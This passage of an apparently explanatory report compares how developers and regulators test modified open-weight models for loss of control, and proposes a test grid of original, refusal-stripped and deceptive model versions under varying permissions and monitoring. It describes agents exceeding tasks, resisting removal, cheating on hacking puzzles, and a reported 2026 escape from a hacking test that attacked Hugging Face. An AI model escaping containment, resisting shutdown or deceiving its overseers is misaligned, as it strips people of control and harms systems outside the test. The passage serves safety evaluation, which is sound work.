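| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Not tested | Tested for biology and hacking | One limited set of tools |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Red lines, but not on the list of risks | Testing recommended | Part of the environment, with no set test |
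| Z.ai's trials of GLM-5.3 | Not in the reported results | Not in the reported results | Not in the reported results |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | Hijacking only | Not tested | One simulated office for hijacking |
| EU Code of Practice | One of four systemic risks | A source of risk to consider | A source of risk to consider |

OpenAI did the most to test modified copies, and the EU Code is the most explicit about loss of control. None of the three sets of tests combined a retrained model with broad permissions and weak supervision. In the invented example, the modified deployments had all three and accounted for 98% of the risk.

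A developer can't test every combination of model version, access and monitoring, but it could test a few bad ones. It might prepare three versions of a model: the original, one without refusals, and one that further training has made deceptive. It could give each version read-only access, then permission to change code, then a simulated cloud account and budget. Running each of these with and without a monitor makes 18 set-ups. In each, the developer could measure how often the agent exceeds its task, whether it stops when told to, and how long it keeps running if someone tries to remove it. Researchers already have separate tests for most of these. A good result wouldn't prove the model safe in every setting, but a bad one would give the developer a clear reason to hold back the weights.

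Such tests also carry the risk that an agent will escape and do harm, and this risk has grown as models have become more capable. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles in 2025, it blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating. In July 2026, agents running on much stronger models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. To learn what its model would do with broad permissions and no supervision, a developer has to simulate those conditions and keep the agent inside the simulation.
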